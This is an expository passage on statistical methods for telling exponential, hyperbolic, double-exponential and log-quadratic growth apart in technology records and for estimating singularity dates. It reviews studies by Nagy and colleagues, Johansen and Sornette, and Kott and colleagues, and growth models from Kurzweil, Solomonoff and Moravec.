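The first two quantities stop being super-exponential after one logarithm, while the hyperbolic curve keeps its singular date after any number of logarithms. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without bound, so does the other, as with a quantity and its logarithm. Similar measures always have the same singular date, or none. But the date may be very hard to see in the data. With time in years, the double logarithm in the table's last row is only 2.8 one second before T.

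Raising a quantity to a positive power changes the exponent of a hyperbolic curve but not the date of its singularity. If storage per unit of volume follows C/(T − t)^p, its cube root follows a hyperbolic curve with exponent p/3 and the same T. Some other changes of scale remove the infinity, such as switching to a score with a maximum or taking the reciprocal. If performance per dollar follows C/(T − t), the cost of a unit of performance is (T − t)/C, which falls linearly to zero at T.

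## Fitting the curves: the 2011 study of six technologies

Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each of their six series. Five years later, Nagy and colleagues fitted the same data with curves that could bend on a log scale, and modeled the scatter around them more realistically. They rejected the exponential for all six series but could not establish which of three other curves was right.

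### The straight-line fit and what it assumes

The model that Koh and Magee used is

log y(t) = α + βt + ε(t),

where y is performance at date t, α sets the level, β is a constant growth rate and ε is the scatter. It rests on four assumptions:

- Linearity: apart from the scatter, log y follows a straight line over time.
- Independence: the scatter at one date is unrelated to the scatter at any other.
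- Equal variance: the scatter is equally large throughout the record.
- Normality: the scatter has a bell-shaped distribution.

Nagy and colleagues examined the residuals of the six straight-line fits and found that the assumptions of linearity and independence both failed. They kept the other two assumptions.

These two failures are easy to confuse. If five machines in a row lie above the line, the trend may be bending upward, or the machines may share a design that made all of them unusually good for their dates. A researcher who allows for a bend but treats the errors as independent could mistake the effect of a shared design for acceleration. Nagy and colleagues therefore relaxed both assumptions in the same model.

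### A curve with an adjustable bend

Just as a logarithmic plot straightens an exponential, a plot of the reciprocal straightens the hyperbolic curve 1/(T − t). In 1964 the statisticians George Box and David Cox published a family of scales that includes both, along with everything in between. It replaces y with

(y^λ − 1)/λ,

where λ is an adjustable number. At λ = 1 this is the raw value minus 1. As λ approaches zero it approaches log y, and at λ = −1 it is 1 − 1/y, which is the reciprocal scale turned upside down.

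Statisticians usually look for the λ that makes the data straightest and then do the rest of their work on that scale. Nagy and colleagues instead set the transformed value equal to α + βt and solved for y, which gives

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

They then compared the logarithm of this curve with the logarithm of the data. They therefore measured errors on the same scale for every fit in the study, so the scores are comparable.

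At λ = 0 the formula divides by zero, so its value there is the limit, exp(α + βt), which is the ordinary exponential. The table gives y when α + βt = 2 and shows how smoothly y changes as λ passes through 0.

| λ | y when α + βt = 2 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 4 | Square of time |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | Tenth power of time |
| 0.01 | 7.2 | Hundredth power of time |
| 0 | 7.4 | Exponential |
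| −0.01 | 7.5 | Hyperbolic, p = 100 |
| −0.1 | 9.3 | Hyperbolic, p = 10 |
| −0.4 | 56 | Hyperbolic, p = 2.5 |
| −0.5 | Infinite | Hyperbolic, p = 2 |

When λ is negative and β positive, the quantity in the outer brackets shrinks over time and reaches zero at

T = −(α + 1/λ)/β.

In terms of T, the bracket equals −λβ(T − t), so the curve is C/(T − t)^p, with p = −1/λ and C = (−λβ)^(−p). For example, if α = 0, β = 0.1 and λ = −0.2, then T is year 50 and p is 5. The curve starts at 1 and reaches about 3 in year 10, 13 in year 20, 98 in year 30 and 3,125 in year 40. The exponential with the same α and β reaches only 55 by year 40.

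Differentiating the curve gives dy/dt = βy^(1 − λ), which is the power law of growth with r = 1 − λ. A negative estimate of λ is therefore evidence that growth accelerated, but it is not separate evidence for a singularity, because the power law implies one whenever λ is negative.

### Correlated errors

A fitted curve means little without a description of how the data scatter around it. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* notes that a curve shaped like the Manhattan skyline would "fit" any data if the error term could account for every discrepancy. Standard errors and p-values usually assume independent errors, and a wrong curve tends to violate that assumption. For example, if an S-shaped curve levels off in 1950 while the population keeps climbing, the later errors all have the same sign.

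Nagy and colleagues let errors at nearby dates resemble each other. In their model the covariance between the errors at dates t and t′ is

σ² exp(−|t − t′|/ρ),

where σ² is the variance of the scatter and ρ is the number of years over which the correlation falls to 37%. If ρ were ten years, errors one year apart would have a correlation of 0.90, errors ten years apart 0.37 and errors thirty years apart 0.05. This form suits patchy historical records because it depends on the gap in years and doesn't need evenly spaced observations. The group also tried three other ways for the correlation to fade with time, and this one fitted best. They estimated the model separately for each of the six series.

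Correlation reduces the amount of information in the data. Two machines whose errors have a correlation of 0.90 provide about as much information about the level of the trend as 1.05 independent machines would. A method that counts them as two independent machines will understate the uncertainty. Allowing for correlation also makes the test of the exponential fairer, since correlated errors could produce a run of points above the straight line. But they can also account for some of the misfit of any curve, which makes it harder to tell the accelerating curves apart.

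### Falling doubling times and uncertain dates

Nagy and colleagues' estimates of λ were negative and statistically significant for all six series. On the flexible curve, this means that doubling times shortened for storage, bandwidth and computing speed, and for the cost version of each.

The doubling time on this curve is −0.693λ(T − t), which falls along a straight line to zero at T. With λ = −0.1, for instance, it shrinks by about 25 days each year. Nagy and colleagues drew this line for each series and extended it to zero to get a singularity date.

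Small changes in λ move that date a long way. The next table is for a hypothetical quantity with a current doubling time of two years.

| λ | Yearly fall in the doubling time | Time left until T |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 51 days | 14 years |
| −0.1 | 25 days | 29 years |
| −0.05 | 13 days | 58 years |
| −0.01 | 2.5 days | 289 years |

The same data can be enough to establish acceleration but not to estimate the singular date, T, with much precision. For example, a confidence interval for λ from −0.15 to −0.01 would exclude zero, and so reject the exponential, but would put T anywhere from 19 to 289 years away.

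Nagy and colleagues wrote that the uncertainties in their estimates were "much too large to enable any meaningful timing" of the singularities, though they thought more data might eventually reduce the uncertainties. They reported the uncertainty as an approximate standard error in years, which probably makes it look more symmetrical than it is. At a given doubling time, halving λ doubles the time left, while doubling λ only halves it, so the range of plausible dates extends much further after the estimate than before it.

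### The two-piece exponential

To allow for a sudden change from one steady growth rate to another, Nagy and colleagues fitted two exponentials that meet at a break date τ:

log y(t) = α + βt + γ(t − τ) + ε(t),

with the γ term present only after τ. The growth rate is β before the break and β + γ after it. Performance itself doesn't jump, because the added term is zero at τ.

People have often chosen such breaks by eye. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray divided the history of computing performance per unit of price into three exponentials, with doubling times of seven years before transistors, 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and one year after that. Kurzweil also described three stages, but his second one ended in 1966, 19 years before Gray's. The two measures differ slightly, since Gray's performance figure also includes the number of bits in each operation, but a disagreement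 this large suggests that the segments depend a good deal on who chooses them.

The investor Steve Jurvetson had warned the Santa Fe group about this, writing that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". The group responded by using maximum likelihood to estimate the break date along with the other parameters. This removed their judgment about where the break falls, although they still decided that there would be only one. They did not interpret the resulting dates as technological revolutions, whereas Nordhaus had treated the break he found around the Second World War as a major change in the history of computing.

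### The double exponential

Nagy and colleagues took their third accelerating curve from Kurzweil:

log y(t) = ζ + exp(η + θt) + ε(t).

Kurzweil had also derived hyperbolic solutions from his own equations. Nagy and colleagues recount in their companion piece that he dismissed them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite resources. Fitting both curves to the same records tested that choice empirically.

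The fit needs the parameter ζ because a change of units adds a constant to log y. Suppose log y is 1, 2, 4 and 8 at equal intervals, so that it doubles each time. Expressing the same quantity in units a thousand times smaller changes these values to 7.9, 8.9, 10.9 and 14.9, which no longer grow by a constant factor. With ζ in the formula, the curve fits equally well in either unit.

A quicker test for a double exponential is to take the logarithm twice and look for a straight line. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* does this for the bandwidth-distance product, a measure of how much data a link carries and how far, from 1840 to 2015. AI Impacts considers the double exponential a good model because the points lie close to a line. But this test leaves out ζ, so its result depends on the units. Agrawal, whose 2016 graph supplied the data, described the same history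 as two exponential regimes.

Nagy and colleagues fitted a double exponential whose growth rate has only an accelerating part, so the rate shrinks towards zero in the distant past. A technology that improved slowly but steadily through the nineteenth century and then sped up would fit this curve poorly. Adding a constant to the growth rate would fix this but require one more parameter, and the group did not try it. Their scores therefore apply only to the form without the constant, and may understate how well the wider family of double exponentials fits.

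### Scoring the four curves

To compare the curves, Nagy and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = (number of parameters) × log(number of data points) − 2 × (log likelihood).

Lower scores are better. For a series with 20 points, each parameter adds 3.0 to the score. The two-piece exponential has one more parameter than the hyperbolic curve, so on such a series its log likelihood must be 1.5 higher to tie. The hyperbolic curve and the double exponential have the same number of parameters, so the difference between their scores depends only on how closely they fit.

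| Curve | Parameters, including two for the scatter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Rejected for all six series |
| Hyperbolic | 5 | The baseline for the comparisons below |
| Double exponential | 5 | Worse BIC than the hyperbolic curve for four series |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | Better BIC than the hyperbolic curve for every series except bandwidth |

The group also computed the Akaike information criterion, a score that adds 2 for each parameter regardless of the amount of data, and got similar results. They preferred BIC because it penalizes extra parameters more heavily.

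The group judged the differences between the three accelerating curves too small to support the order this table suggests. The two-piece exponential scored better on five of the six series, but that does not settle the matter. If two curves were equally good and each series were equally likely to favor either one, a given curve would have an 11% chance of scoring better on at least five of the six. The series are also not independent. Computer speed and speed per dollar, for instance, both come from the history of the same few technologies.

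### Rejecting the exponential

The evidence against the exponential is much stronger, and Nagy and colleagues obtained it in two ways. First, the exponential is the special case λ = 0 of their flexible curve, and the estimates of λ differed significantly from zero. Second, it is the special case γ = 0 of the two-piece exponential, so they could use a likelihood ratio test, a test of whether extra parameters raise the likelihood by more than chance would explain. With two extra parameters, the standard threshold at the 5% level is a rise of 3.0 in the log likelihood. The two-piece exponential fit significantly better than the exponential for all six series.

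The likelihood ratio test probably rejects γ = 0 somewhat too easily. If γ is zero, the break date τ has no effect on the curve, but the search for the best τ can still find a date at which random scatter resembles a change of slope. The standard threshold doesn't fully allow for that search. The test based on λ avoids this problem, and both tests led to the same conclusion for every series, so the rejection seems secure.

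The same test doesn't work for comparing the hyperbolic curve with the two-piece exponential, because neither is a special case of the other. Nagy and colleagues could compare those two only by the information criteria, and concluded that they could not reject either in favor of the other.

The 2011 study rejected a single constant growth rate over the whole record. Growth was therefore faster late in the record than early on, but this doesn't show that it was still accelerating at the end. A two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbolic curve on five of the six series, even though it grows at a constant rate forever after its break and so isn't super-exponential in the sense of eventually overtaking every exponential. The data left the choice among curves open, so the study doesn't prove that doubling times will keep shrinking.

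Nagy and colleagues thought the best-scoring curve, the two-piece exponential, would probably predict poorly, since a history with one unexplained break might easily have another. They thought the double exponential might predict best, although it scored third. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues measured how forecast errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead.

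### The log-quadratic curve

The four curves that Nagy and colleagues fitted did not include the log-quadratic curve, e^(t²). It would have been easy to include, because it adds only one term, kt², to the straight line. It would have had five parameters, the same number as the hyperbolic curve and the double exponential, and it accelerates more gently than either. Nagy and colleagues therefore tested no smooth curve between the exponential and the double exponential, and their results can't show whether one would have fitted better.

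Published log-quadratic fits to long computing records are hard to find. The closest comparison is *Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory study of more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. The researchers had no accepted measure of a weapon's overall performance, so they built one by multiplying together powers of the projectile's speed, its mass, the effective range and the rate of fire. They then fitted five curves to the result.

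| Curve | BIC | R² | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −303 | 0.942 | 13.3% |
| Log-quadratic | −326 | 0.955 | 11.2% |
| Log-cubic, with t³ in place of t² | −315 | 0.950 | 17.9% |
| Double exponential | −318 | 0.955 | 11.4% |
| Piecewise exponential, break at 1832 | −334 | 0.961 | 15.3% |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. For the last column, Kott and colleagues separately fitted each curve only to the weapons that a forecaster in 1800 or 1900 could have known about, then compared its predictions with later weapons.

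The researchers chose the log-quadratic curve as the best overall, citing its simplicity as well as its scores. On this curve, the doubling time of the composite measure falls from about 180 years in 1300 to 45 in 1600 and 23 in 2000. The piecewise exponential had the best BIC but the second-worst forecasts. Its break in 1832 matches a burst of invention, including the percussion cap, that a forecaster in 1800 could not have foreseen.

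These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because each of the five curves was fitted to a different version of weapon performance. Kott and colleagues estimated the powers in their composite measure together with each curve, so the power on effective range, for example, varied from 1.64 to 2.70. With the exponential, the power on the rate of fire fell to 0.02, which Kott and colleagues found implausible given how hard armies had worked to make weapons fire faster. They set the exponential aside partly for that reason. Each curve may fit well partly because the fitting procedure adjusted the measure to suit it.

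The 2011 study did not fit a hyperbolic curve, so it can't test a log-quadratic curve against one that becomes infinite at a particular date. The log-quadratic and double exponential curves both stay finite, and their forecast errors on 800 years of weapons data differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

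## Why different curves pass through the same points

Curves that nearly match over past data can diverge widely later. An invented example shows roughly how long they stay close and how much data a researcher would need to tell them apart.

### Three curves matched at year 0

Suppose a quantity is growing at 0.25 per year in year 0, a doubling time of 2.8 years, and its growth rate is rising by 0.0025 each year. A log-quadratic curve, a double exponential and a hyperbolic curve can all have exactly this growth rate and this yearly rise in year 0. If y is the quantity divided by its size in year 0, the curves are:

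- log-quadratic: log y = 0.25t + 0.00125t²
- double exponential: log y = 25(e^(0.01t) − 1)
- hyperbolic: log y = −25·log(1 − t/100)

The hyperbolic curve has an exponent p of 25 and becomes infinite in year 100. The table gives log y for each curve, and the last column compares the values of y itself.

| Year | Log-quadratic | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Highest y divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
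| −30 | −6.38 | −6.48 | −6.56 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 8.63 | 8.75 | 8.92 | 1.34 |
| 60 | 19.50 | 20.55 | 22.91 | 30 |
| 90 | 32.63 | 36.49 | 57.56 | 68 billion |
| 100 | 37.50 | 42.96 | Infinite | Infinite |

Between year −30 and year 30, the quantity grows 3.3 million-fold on the log-quadratic curve, 4.1 million-fold on the double exponential and 5.3 million-fold on the hyperbolic curve. Yet the highest curve is never more than 1.34 times the lowest during those 60 years. On a logarithmic plot showing all that growth, the widest gap between the curves would take up about 2% of the height.

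The growth rates are also close in year 30, when the doubling times are 2.13, 2.05 and 1.94 years. By year 90 the doubling times are about 18, 14 and 3 months.

### Why the curves separate so late

The growth rate g is the first derivative of log y, and its yearly rise g′ is the second. The three curves have the same g and g′ in year 0, so they first differ in the third derivative, g″, the rate at which the yearly rise changes.

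Differentiating the earlier rules for g′ gives g″ for each kind of curve. On a log-quadratic curve g′ is constant, so g″ is zero. On a double exponential g′ = cg, so g″ = cg′ = g′²/g. On a hyperbolic curve g′ = g²/p, so g″ = 2gg′/p = 2g′²/g. In the example, these values are 0, 0.000025 and 0.00005. The ratio 0 : 1 : 2 holds whenever the three curves have the same g and g′ at some date.

A difference in the third derivative changes log y in proportion to the cube of the time since the match, so the gap between the curves stays small for years. The hyperbolic curve is 0.9% above the log-quadratic one 10 years after year 0, 8% above it after 20 years, and 34% above it after 30. Differences in higher derivatives also widen the gap, increasingly so as the hyperbolic curve approaches its singular date.

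A real fit brings the curves even closer, because it adjusts each curve's parameters to reduce the errors over the whole record instead of matching the curves at a single date. For example, suppose we fit a log-quadratic curve to the logarithms of noise-free values from the hyperbolic curve for years −30 to 30. The fitted curve is typically off by less than 4%, and its largest error is 12%, in year 30. By year 90, it is too low by a factor of about 30 billion.

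Nagy and colleagues fitted curves to six technology records. The curves are "clustered tightly" within the range of the data but "diverge wildly" when extrapolated.

### How much scatter hides the difference

Computing records scatter by much more than 4%. Nordhaus's sources disagreed by up to a factor of three about the same early machine. Suppose the observations in the example have a more modest scatter around the true curve, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm (a factor of 1.35). A typical observation then misses the true curve by about as much as the widest gap between the three curves.

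R² is almost useless for choosing between these curves, because nearly all the variation in the data comes from growth of five million-fold. If the hyperbolic curve generated the data, it and the best log-quadratic curve would both have an R² of about 0.9954, and even a plain exponential would reach 0.989. Similarly, in the simulations in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, which used curves from pharmacology and biochemistry, R² rarely changed before the third or fourth decimal place, even when the model was much worse.

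In the same simulations, BIC was considerably better than R² at identifying the right model. But BIC helps little when the models differ by less than the scatter. With 20 independent observations spread evenly from year −30 to year 30, the right curve would beat the wrong one by only 0.4 BIC points on average, and the wrong curve would score better in nearly four out of ten such records.

A BIC gap of 6 means odds of about 20 to 1 between two curves that seemed equally plausible beforehand. To expect a gap that large, a researcher would need about 400 independent observations from the same 60 years, or about 40 if the scatter were 0.1 instead of 0.3. So it isn't surprising that the 2011 study couldn't rank the accelerating curves by BIC.

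Correlated errors make it even harder to tell the curves apart. Suppose the correlation time ρ in Nagy and colleagues' error model is ten years. Then a 60-year record, however many machines it includes, provides at most as much information about the overall level of the trend as 1 + 60/(2 × 10) = 4 independent observations.

Correlated errors similarly limit how well the data can distinguish the curves, because errors that drift over a decade look much like the slow bend that separates a hyperbolic curve from a log-quadratic one. With ρ at ten years and the scatter still at 0.3, the expected BIC gap would never exceed about 0.3, however many machines the record included between year −30 and year 30. Extending the record to year 60 would raise that limit to about 10, so waiting for later data would help far more than adding data from the same period.

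### The trade-off between the singular date and the exponent

Even after choosing a hyperbolic curve, a researcher still has trouble estimating its singular date, T. The growth rate at time t is p/(T − t), where p is the exponent, so a later T with a larger p can give the same growth rate in the middle of the record. Only the curve's bend, which reflects how quickly the growth rate rises, distinguishes these combinations. If g is the growth rate and g′ is its yearly rise, the time left until T is g/g′ and the exponent is g²/g′.

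The data determine g much more precisely than g′. With the 20 independent observations in the example, the 95% range for g extends only about 3% either side of 0.25, while the range for g′ extends about 35% either side of 0.0025. The singular date could then be from about year 75 to about year 150, with exponents from 19 to 38. If the errors persist for ten years, the range is about year 70 to year 190, even with data on unlimited machines. Either way, the data clearly reject an exponential, for which g′ is zero.

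Johansen and Sornette found the same trade-off in historical records of population, world output and stock prices (*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, 2001). When they estimated T and the exponent together, they found many solutions whose errors differed by at most a few percent, so they fixed T at several dates and found the best exponent for each. The table shows their results for the logarithm of a world stock index from 1920 to 2000, with an added column for the growth rate that each fit implies in 1972.

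| Assumed singular date T | Fitted exponent p | Growth rate in 1972, p/(T − 1972) |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 0.88 | 0.0129 |
| 2050 | 1.01 | 0.0129 |
| 2060 | 1.14 | 0.0130 |

Each ten-year delay in T raises the exponent by 0.13, which leaves the growth rate in 1972 almost unchanged. Johansen and Sornette describe the exponents they got by this method as reliable and unique. That is fair for a given T, but the method can't determine which T is right.

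Their population fits show the trade-off less clearly, because the formula and the data vary as well as the date. A hyperbolic curve fitted to population from year 0 to 1999 gave an exponent of 1.9 and a singular date of 2078, half a century later than the forecast made in 1960. Adding oscillations that become faster as T approaches cut the typical error by almost three quarters and moved the date to 2056, with an exponent of 1.4. A second solution of the same formula gave a date of 2079 and an exponent of 1.7.

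Johansen and Sornette tested the date's stability by dropping observations from either end of the record and refitting the oscillating curve. Removing early observations made little difference, but removing late ones changed the date considerably.

| Last observation | Singular date T | Exponent p |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 1.20 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 1.25 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 1.24 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 1.39 |
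| 1999 | 2062 | 1.46 |

The paper summarized these results as 2052 ± 10 years, leaving out the fit that ended in 1970. That range looks too narrow. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, and the main record has only 18 observations. The singular date also moved 28 years later as the record grew by 29 years, so the time remaining hardly changed. The range also leaves out other formulas, including the paper's own simpler curve, which gives 2078.

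For the Dow Jones index since 1790, they used a still more flexible formula. Its three best solutions put T in 2053, 2046 and 2067, and their errors differed by less than 0.3%.

Fixing the exponent in advance removes the trade-off. If p is 1, the reciprocal of the quantity falls in a straight line and reaches zero at T. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plotted the reciprocal of world population and found that the line for 1700–2000 reaches zero in 2030. Yakovenko considers this a better way to find T than the logarithmic plots that Johansen and Sornette used. The reciprocal plot is easier to read, but much of the precision in its estimate of T comes from assuming that p is 1.

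Yakovenko defends the assumption that the exponent is 1 partly by citing 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 as Johansen and Sornette's exponents for population, but those are their exponents for the stock index. Their exponents for population ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Yakovenko's own fit, which includes later data and allows for the slowdown after 2000, is better support for an exponent of 1, though it uses a different formula.

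### How to report a singular date

A best estimate of T with a symmetrical error bar hides most of these problems. A profile likelihood is more informative because it shows how well each possible date fits the data. To compute it, the researcher fixes T at one date, adjusts all the other parameters to make the data as probable as possible, and records the resulting likelihood. Repeating this for each date gives a curve of likelihood against T.

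*Driving the Model to Its Limit* explains how to turn such a profile into a confidence interval. For a 95% interval, the researcher keeps every value of T whose log likelihood is within 1.92 of the best, or whose likelihood is at least 15% as high. If the profile never falls below that threshold as T moves into the future, the interval has no upper end, and statisticians call the parameter non-identifiable. According to *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function*, more data may fix the problem when the profile is flat on only one side, but a completely flat profile results from the model's structure.

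Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, applied this approach to stock-market bubbles. Their formula includes accelerating oscillations, and at T the price's growth rate becomes infinite while the price stays finite. They interpret T as the most probable end of the bubble. One case is the Shanghai stock index, which rose by about 150% in a year and peaked on 12 June 2015. Fitting the formula to the 180 days before the peak gave a best estimate of T in early July and a second candidate on 18 June. The likelihood of the first was only 1.56 times that of the second, which they considered too small a difference to choose between them.

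Filimonov and colleagues also warn that an ordinary profile can make T look too certain, because at each date it uses the best values of the other parameters as if the researcher knew them exactly. Their modified profile corrects for this by lowering the likelihood of dates that depend on very finely tuned values of those parameters.

The estimate of scatter is a familiar special case. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by the number of observations underestimates the variance, because the curve was fitted to those same observations. The modified profile divides by the number of observations minus the number of fitted parameters. With 18 observations and seven parameters, the divisor falls from 18 to 11, which raises the estimated variance by 64%.

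Finally, they repeat the analysis over windows of different lengths, typically 100 to 750 days, to see which dates persist. A researcher with a technology record could do the same by varying the first and last years. If T keeps moving later as the record gets longer, the report should include that pattern as well as the latest estimate.

The profile should also include the possibility that there is no singular date. This corresponds to an exponential, the limit of the hyperbolic curve as T goes to infinity. Plotting the likelihood against 1/(years until T) puts the exponential at zero, so it fits on the plot. In the example, measured from year 0, the range from year 75 to year 150 becomes 0.013 to 0.007.

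Hüsler and Sornette got a singular date, T, of 3939 from world population for 1970–2008. Their two carbon dioxide fits gave 2304 for the earlier period and 2132 for the later one. For both population and carbon dioxide, an exponential fitted the data about as well as the singular curve. Since 3939 is some 1,900 years beyond the end of a 38-year record, it is better to report that the data don't determine T than to report the year.

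T can also look well determined when the formula is wrong. If the record in the example had followed the log-quadratic curve, a hyperbolic fit would still have produced a best date, at about year 104, and a confidence interval of similar width. The profile for T would not have revealed the mistake, so the researcher has to fit the finite curves separately, with errors measured on the same scale, and publish their likelihoods beside the profile.

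Even a full probability distribution for T can leave out this uncertainty. Roodman (2020) fitted a model with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BCE. The fit was close, with most historical observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's distribution. Given output in 2019, the model implied that an explosion was practically inevitable, with a median date of 2047. Roodman considered that near-certainty implausible. The spread of dates in such a model reflects random shocks but is still conditional on the growth law the modeler chose.

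A researcher can account for the other curves by giving each a weight. If the hyperbolic, log-quadratic and double exponential curves seemed equally plausible beforehand and fit equally well, the probability of any singularity would be about one third, because only the hyperbolic curve has one. The probability of a singularity between year 75 and year 150 would then be roughly 32%, not 95%. Someone might have a good reason to favor one growth law, but it would have to come from outside the record, such as from knowledge of what drives the growth.

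## Choosing a formula from the cause of growth

If the records don't show which curve is right, an explanation of why computing improves might. Several researchers have written such explanations as equations, usually starting from the idea that better computers help people design better computers. They disagree about the strength of this feedback, which determines whether the curve has a singular date.

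### Kurzweil's equation

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and N is the resources that people devote to computing. Kurzweil assumes that computer power is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computer power times resources. Together these assumptions give

dW/dt = cNW,

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is cN, so the shape of the curve depends entirely on how resources change over time:

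- If N is constant, W grows exponentially.
- If N rises by a fixed amount each year, so does the growth rate, and W follows the log-quadratic curve, e^(t²).
- If N rises by a fixed percentage each year, W follows a double exponential. This is Kurzweil's choice.
- If N is proportional to W, dW/dt is proportional to W², and W follows the hyperbolic curve 1/(T − t).

In the next table, knowledge and resources both start out growing at 10% a year, and the entries give knowledge relative to year 0.

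| Year | N rises by a fixed amount | N rises by a fixed percentage | N is proportional to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.87 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 | Infinite |
| 20 | 55 | 595 | None |

Kurzweil took the exponential growth of resources, N, as given. Sandberg objects that the economy and the population supply those resources and presumably benefit from knowledge, W, so it isn't clear to him why N should keep growing at the same rate however fast W grows. He adds that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would produce a finite-time singularity.

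Positive feedback produces a singularity if resources (N) rise as a power of knowledge (W), even a tiny one. If each doubling of W raised N by only 1%, dW/dt would be proportional to W^1.014, which is enough for a singular date. But "any positive feedback" is slightly too broad. If N rises with the logarithm of W, the feedback is still positive, but dW/dt is proportional to W·log W, which gives a double exponential with no singular date. In Kurzweil's own solution, N always equals a constant plus a multiple of log W, so each tenfold increase in knowledge comes with the same fixed addition to resources.

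The choice between the double exponential and the hyperbola therefore depends on whether a tenfold increase in knowledge adds a fixed amount to the resources for computing or multiplies them by a fixed factor. A researcher could measure spending on computing and speed per dollar and compare how they have moved together. This would not show whether knowledge causes resources to grow, because spending and speed per dollar also move together in Kurzweil's model, where knowledge has no effect on resources.

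Kurzweil also defends W·log W with an argument about networks. If the Internet doubles in size, he argues, its value to him rises but does not double. He assumes that the value of a network of n users is proportional to log n for each user, and therefore to n·log n in total. This is less than the n² that Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed. A growth rate of W + W·log W then gives the double exponential.

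The intuition behind this argument is too imprecise to choose between the two formulas. When a network grows from one million users to a billion, log n becomes 1.5 times as large and n^0.07 becomes 1.6 times as large. Nobody can judge the value of the Internet to a user precisely enough to tell these apart, yet a growth law of W^1.07 implies a singularity at a finite date, while W·log W does not.

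Ord independently found a similar case for the logarithm. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers improving AI, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Growth is then proportional to A·log A. But he warns that duplicated work, or ideas that become harder to find, could easily change this relationship. Kurzweil's remaining reason for rejecting a power above 1 was that infinite knowledge seemed impossible, which is an argument from the law's consequences rather than its cause.

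### Computers that speed up their own design

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. Ord retells the idea in its simplest form. Suppose computing speed takes two years to double. The machines doing the research then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, and all the doublings together take four years.

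The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), includes human scientists and a budget. It has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on machines. At R = 1 and the initial prices, a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff set A to 0.173, so that x doubles every four years while the community has size 1, and every two years once machines have doubled its size. Combining the equations gives

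dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² term makes the community grow hyperbolically. Solomonoff calculated that it would become infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Exact solutions give times about a tenth of a year shorter in each case. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long.

The singular date depends much more on the second equation's assumption that every doubling of x takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead takes 50% more research than the last, the doublings in the two-year version take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each takes twice as much research as the last, the faster machines exactly offset the extra research, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. If each takes more than twice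 as much, the growth rate falls. Solomonoff knew that he was relying on continued technical progress, for which, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Ord notes that Moore's law has required increasing amounts of labour and capital.

Moravec's models relate computer speed V to knowledge W and leave out the budget. His 1999 note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, starts with the assumption that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor, so V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the new knowledge, dW/dt = V, and V follows −1/t, a hyperbola with a singularity at t = 0.

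Moravec considered a mixture most realistic, in which people keep working at their steady pace and computers add to it. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, and

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1).

Long before the singularity, V is almost exactly the exponential e^t. Three time units before it, V is still only 5% higher. If Moore's law doubles speed every 18 months, a time unit is about 2.2 years, so six and a half years before the singularity the computers' contribution would still be too small to distinguish from the scatter in the data.

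Moravec soon decided that V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of knowledge takes longer to search. When he tried weaker links between V and W, he still got a singularity with the square root or fourth root of W in the exponent, but not with V proportional to W. He got one again when he assumed that the number of computers also grew in proportion to W, which made the world's total computing power proportional to W².

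Kurzweil and Moravec disagree about how computing speed depends on world knowledge, a relationship nobody has measured. Kurzweil lists innovations such as pipelined processors and the fast Fourier transform, and says that each multiplies the benefit of the others. He then assumes that speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, and calls this conservative. The assumption lowers his forecast and also removes the singular date he would have got by combining V = e^W with his own rule for adding knowledge. World knowledge has no natural unit, so neither man could check his assumption against data. If W counts independent ideas, Moravec's first version seems reasonable. If W is defined as whatever makes speed proportional to it, Kurzweil's assumption is true by definition, but his claim about how fast W accumulates then needs separate evidence.

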